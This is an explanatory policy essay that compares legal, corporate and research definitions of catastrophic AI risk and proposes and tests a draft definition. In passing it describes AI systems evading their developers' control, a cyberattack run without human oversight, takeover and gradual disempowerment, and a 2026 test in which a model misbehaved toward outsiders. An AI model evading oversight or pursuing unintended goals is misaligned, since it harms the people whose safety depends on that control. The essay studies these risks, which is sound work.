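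Before the survey began, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. Six experts had tested the survey, thinking aloud as they answered, and said the original threshold was too low. Some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year, so existing losses would have counted as catastrophic. The researchers left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels.

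Even the new threshold of $100 billion is low for something labelled "economic collapse", since it is about 0.1 percent of what the world produces in a year. The study doesn't record whether an expert who gave a risk a 15 percent chance of catastrophe was picturing a million deaths, a large financial loss or the end of democracy. The researchers acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the examples at each level may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

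Readers can therefore easily mistake the headline results for forecasts of mass death. Earlier forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute much lower estimates like these to the stricter definition. The mix of respondents probably affects the results too, because specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

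The study's ranking of risks is more useful than its percentages, though the average severity scores of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The study is fairly good evidence that many specialists see a substantial chance of very large harm from several sources, including some, like the concentration of power, that the American state laws don't mention.

### How far apart the numbers are

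| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
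| Delphi study | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more | $100,000 |

The last column divides the money threshold by the number of people. OpenAI's figure is only a rough guide, because "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000.

The casualty threshold in the Delphi study is 20,000 times higher than in SB 53, but the money threshold is only 100 times higher. The financial loss treated as equivalent to one casualty is therefore 200 times larger in SB 53. Nobody seems to have chosen these ratios deliberately. They also aren't quite comparable, because SB 53 includes serious injuries and only property losses, while the Delphi study includes only deaths and financial losses of any kind.

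At California's rate of $20 million in damage per casualty, $100 billion corresponds to 5,000 casualties, so a risk can reach the top of the Delphi scale far more easily through financial damage than through deaths. A disaster with the same ratio of damage to casualties would reach OpenAI's casualty threshold long before its financial one.

The other definitions' thresholds for deaths and financial losses also fall at different levels of the Delphi scale. Fifty deaths would be "substantial" harm, the middle level, but a $1 billion loss would be "severe". OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths would be "severe", while its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in losses would be "catastrophic".

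These thresholds are all far lower than the older ones for global catastrophes. On the six-step scale that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for biological threats, 50 deaths would be an "event", the second-lowest step. Even the Delphi study's threshold of 1 million deaths is a hundredth of their figure for a global catastrophic risk. COVID-19's death toll was about 15 times the Delphi threshold, but Yassif and colleagues did not count it as a GCBR.

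Some of the variation among definitions makes sense because they have different consequences. A company that meets California's threshold has to write and publish documents, so including too many risks does little harm. OpenAI's framework can require the company to halt development of a model, which is a good reason to reserve it for larger harms. But an official who reads that a model poses "catastrophic risk" needs to know whose definition is being used to understand what the phrase means.

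### What a number is good for

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that people can check it after a disaster. Coroners can count the dead and insurers can add up the losses, so a company cannot easily claim that the disaster fell below the threshold. It could still argue that its model did not "materially contribute", which may be harder to settle in court. A published threshold also gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. In 2026, one group of outside reviewers had to write their own definition of severe harm because the developer had given none.

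A death threshold is much less definite before an event, because nobody can measure how many people an unreleased model will kill. A developer has to imagine how the harm might happen, decide which capabilities it would require and test for those, much as the Johns Hopkins researchers listed the traits of dangerous pathogens. Two developers could therefore use the same figure of 50 deaths and reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

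A numerical threshold is also a poor way to separate rare disasters from steady losses. At its present rate, malaria will kill about 2.5 million people over the Delphi study's five-year horizon, well past the threshold for a catastrophe. The "single incident" rule in the state laws avoids this problem, but it also excludes harm that builds up gradually.

A functional test such as the control criterion depends on what a disaster does to society and whether anyone could stop it, so it can cover harms that have no natural unit, such as the permanent loss of free elections. The Delphi researchers tried to place such harms on a numbered scale. They were unsure whether authoritarian rule belongs with 1 million deaths or 100 million, which suggests that placing these harms takes a lot of guesswork.

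The control criterion would be hard to enforce because a regulator would have to show that a disaster was beyond the combined ability of the world's governments and companies to control, and a developer's lawyers could always argue that some agency might have coped. OpenAI can use its "irremediable" criterion because it applies the test itself, to broad categories of risk, without court review. A law that fined companies for misjudging a risk would need something closer to a numerical threshold.

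Drafters can combine a numerical threshold with a test based on control, and to some extent they already do. In SB 53, the number applies only together with a description of what the model did, including whether it evaded control. But SB 53 uses "control" to mean a developer's or user's control over a model, while the 2017 definition uses it to mean the world's control over a disaster. A model could escape its developer without causing harm that governments could not contain.

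## Applying the definition to AI, and where it fails

A search of AI laws, company policies and research papers found none that cites the 2017 definition as its model. Writers on biological risk quote it, as Johnson does in *For the Good of the Globe*, but it does not seem to have spread to AI policy. The search could easily have missed a footnote, so such a citation may exist.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked outside AI for a definition of "loss of control" over AI, a narrower idea than catastrophic AI risk. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they examined how other safety-critical industries use the phrase. Car regulators use it when a vehicle rotates away from the driver's intended path. The nuclear industry uses it for both a runaway chain reaction and a lost radioactive source. The group found no definition that would work for AI.

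The Johns Hopkins Center's own work on AI has the closest link to the 2017 article. Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, who helped write that article, also worked with Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues on *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). But neither that preprint, with 62 references, nor its 2025 successor, with 66, cites the 2017 article. The group instead builds on American rules for "dual-use research of concern", which is legitimate biology that someone could misuse to do great harm.

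### The Center's advice on testing AI

Pannu and colleagues argue that developers should rank biological dangers by their consequences and test for the worst ones first. They say that testing a model for every possible accident or crime involving biology would be "an infeasibly large challenge", and that the resulting restrictions would sacrifice too much scientific knowledge. They would start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or something comparable in animals, plants or the environment.

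The reasoning of Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues resembles the control criterion. They warn that once such harms begin, "there may be limited opportunity to stop them". The 2025 version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, adds that a toxin or a germ that doesn't spread between people can cause many casualties but is self-limiting, while a pandemic can keep growing and the measures needed to contain it do harm of their own. The researchers acknowledge that their ranking departs from traditional biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, less serious accidents.

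Both versions advise testing what a model enables people to do, rather than what it knows about pathogens on a list. Lists are easy to follow, but they miss new threats and can make people feel safer than they are. The same objection applies to the list of behaviors in SB 53.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants restrictions to be narrow. On its *AIxBio* page, the Center says governments should, at a minimum, address AI that makes it much easier to revive dangerous viruses that no longer circulate or to create new pathogens, either of which could start a pandemic. A 2026 framework that Pannu helped write would leave most biological data open to AI developers and protect only a small, high-risk portion, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

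This advice covers only one kind of AI risk, so anyone who wants a definition of catastrophic AI risk in general has to copy the 2017 article's method.

### The method and a draft definition

Schoch-Spana and colleagues took seven steps that an AI researcher could repeat:

1. They named the sources of harm: nature, deliberate release and escape from a laboratory.
2. They stated criteria, such as suddenness and a disaster beyond anyone's control.
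3. They identified lasting damage to society as a defining characteristic.
4. They tried the criteria on past epidemics and imagined attacks.
5. They admitted that some cases were unclear, such as an anthrax attack on a city.
6. They described what they were leaving out and explained why it still mattered.
7. They published outside commentaries alongside the definition.

The following definition applies those steps to AI. It is an original illustration and does not come from any law, policy or paper.

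> A catastrophic AI risk is a possible event or process in which AI systems materially contribute to extraordinary, widespread harm, and which governments and companies together could not stop or reverse before it did lasting damage to populations, governments, economies, social stability or global security.

The definition of catastrophic AI risk covers four sources of harm: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, accidents, and the combined effects of many systems that each work as intended. All but accidents come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which organizes its survey of the field around those three causes of risk. It treats accidents as something that makes every other risk worse.

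The deciding criterion is whether institutions could stop or reverse the harm in time. "Could" refers to what governments and companies would realistically do with the plans and resources they have, which settles the question about the 2017 wording that arose from the case of HIV/AIDS. "Lasting" means ten years or more, a threshold that is arbitrary but specific enough for critics to challenge.

The draft definition leaves out biased hiring software, fraud and fatal accidents that society can recover from. These make up much of the harm AI has already caused, and they need their own laws and funding.

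### Five test cases

Five cases can test the draft against a threshold modeled on SB 53, which starts above 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The first four are invented:

- A frontier model that runs railway signals makes an error, and 60 people die.
- Someone starts a pandemic with expert-level help from an AI model.
- An AI system carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and cuts off a large region's electricity for months, with few direct deaths.
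- Over 15 years, a small group uses AI to take over most economic and political decisions.
- In July 2026, an AI model misbehaved toward outsiders during a UK AI Security Institute test, with no reported harm.

| Case | Threshold modeled on SB 53 | Draft definition |
|---|---|---|
| Railway accident | Deadly enough, but the behavior is not on the list | No, because society can recover |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes, if the model's help went beyond public information | Yes, if it could outrun the world's response and do lasting damage |
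| Power failure | Depends on the damage to property | Unclear |
| Concentration of power | No, because there is no single incident | Yes, if nobody could reverse it |
| 2026 test incident | No | No, though it may be evidence of a wider risk |

The list in SB 53 is meant to distinguish events like the railway accident, caused by a signaling error, from events like a pandemic. A death count alone would put both in the same class.

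The power failure is hard to classify under either test. Closed businesses and lost wages are probably not property damage, so a blackout could cost an economy tens of billions of dollars and still miss the financial threshold if the attack wrecked little equipment. It could meet the casualty threshold instead, but only if courts counted patients who died because hospitals lost power. Applying the draft definition requires guessing whether other countries could help restore the supply and whether the economy would recover within ten years, and careful people could easily disagree about both.

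The draft works best for the concentration of power, which the numerical threshold misses completely. But this case also shows a flaw carried over from the 2017 definition. The control criterion assumes that governments and companies want to stop the disaster. That is reasonable for most pandemics, but here a government or company may be the one taking power, and its strength makes the harm harder to reverse. A better test would be whether the people losing power could still get it back, for example through elections, courts or rival institutions.

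### A short history and no natural source

Schoch-Spana and colleagues could test their criteria on centuries of epidemics, but AI has no comparable record. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased lending, but they classify these as individual or local risks. Their historical examples of catastrophe are the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs each of six AI risks with a similar historical precedent. Such analogies can suggest how a disaster might unfold, but they can't show how often AI will cause one.

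Recent evidence on AI also goes out of date quickly. At a 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts on AI and biology, one participant noted that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A study of how influenza spreads remains useful for much longer, even though the virus mutates.

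AI also differs from viruses, which can emerge naturally, because people have to build and deploy an AI system before it can hurt anyone. This makes prevention easier in one way, because a government can order a company to stop. But catastrophic AI risk is harder to define, because AI is becoming part of ordinary work. If most engineers use AI, it will have contributed something to nearly every industrial disaster. The words "materially contribute" then have to exclude most of those disasters, and neither SB 53 nor the draft definition specifies how large a contribution has to be.

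### Two meanings of control

In SB 53, "control" means control of an AI system, which does not guarantee control of a disaster. A model could follow its user's instructions perfectly and still help start a pandemic that nobody can contain.

Even within AI, definitions of loss of control vary. Stix and colleagues compare several and find that the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the EU's Code of Practice does not. The definition in a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would cover harmless cases, such as a bank's chatbot giving a customer a recipe.

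Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a useful way to separate the ideas. They write the gap between what AI can do and what society can prevent as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time *t* and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, limit and interrupt them. They treat recovery after a catastrophe as a separate quantity. A society could therefore fail to prevent a disaster and still rebuild. They concede that neither term in the equation has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand, and a widening gap does not prove that existing safeguards are inadequate.

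A further problem is that an AI-assisted pandemic is both a GCBR, because of the pathogen, and a catastrophic AI risk, because of the AI's help. Chin includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the six AI risks and describes this risk as deliberate human misuse of a capable model. The overlap does not hinder prevention, since an AI company can restrict its model while a health ministry stocks vaccines. But anyone who adds an estimate of biological risk to an estimate of AI risk will count the same pandemic twice.

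### Slow catastrophes

Palmer and colleagues' objection to the word "sudden" is more serious for AI than for biology, because several of the most widely discussed AI dangers are slow. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. A definition that requires suddenness covers only decisive risks.

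Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) finds a similar gap in a version of Anthropic's safety policy, under which Anthropic assessed each model's catastrophic risk separately. Several models could each stay below the danger threshold but exceed it together. Automation across many industries could also add up to a catastrophe even if no single system posed a catastrophic risk.

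Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling.

Sienicki and Sienicki break such a process into steps: AI systems take over important decisions, people's real influence shrinks, and the realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the power to overrule or replace the systems. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and evidence that companies are handing decisions to AI supports only the first.

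If the definition drops "sudden" and sets no minimum number of deaths, it could cover almost any social change that somebody dislikes, and it would not help anyone set priorities. Grey and Segerie's catalog of AI risks includes the possibility that people stay safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. That future might be sad, but an agency that had to treat it as equal to a pandemic would struggle to decide what to do first.

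To address this, the draft definition includes slow harms only if institutions could not reverse them. That excludes a temporary rise in unemployment, for example, even a painful one. This criterion works less well for forecasting. Early in a slow process, people can still change course, so the harm looks reversible. By the time everyone agrees that it is irreversible, it is too late to prevent it. A regulator would have to act on a prediction that people will lose the ability to change course, and there is very little data to base that prediction on.

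### Severity and persistence instead of suddenness

*The Loss of Control Playbook* avoids the word "sudden" by using two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these scales and drew three categories from them:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Its cost falls below the level that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to identify national-level events.
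- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Persistence is a better criterion than suddenness because it concerns whether anyone can still stop the harm, which is why speed matters. The three categories also let an official take a problem seriously without calling it a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions people will "cry wolf" over minor failures and make the larger danger seem unreal.

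But the scales are less precise than they look. The group used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so a harm that was permanent but did little economic damage, as the end of free elections might, could score low on both. The group also says that the boundaries between categories are not exact. The report leaves out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for the group's method, so the problem of slow catastrophes remains unsolved. The report covers loss of control through misaligned goals or malfunctions, which excludes a pandemic that someone deliberately started with AI's help.

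Stix and colleagues' practical advice depends less on the definition. They recommend limiting where people deploy an AI system, what tools it can access and what it has permission to do, because researchers don't yet understand which capabilities would lead to loss of control. A hospital or a power company could follow that advice without deciding which category a future accident would belong to.

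### Whether the worst cases distract from present harms

Some critics object that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from people whom AI is already hurting. Schoch-Spana and colleagues anticipated this objection for biology in 2017, writing that naming a special category "is not to divert attention from the larger world of biological events". This states their intention, but it is not evidence about what happens when people hear more about catastrophes.

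Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

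This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But it has little bearing on budgets or legislators' time, which are limited. An evaluator who spends a month testing a model for pandemic risk can't spend that month testing it for bias. The Center's researchers accept this kind of trade-off when they prioritize the most consequential biological harms, and experiments with news headlines can't show whether they have the balance right.
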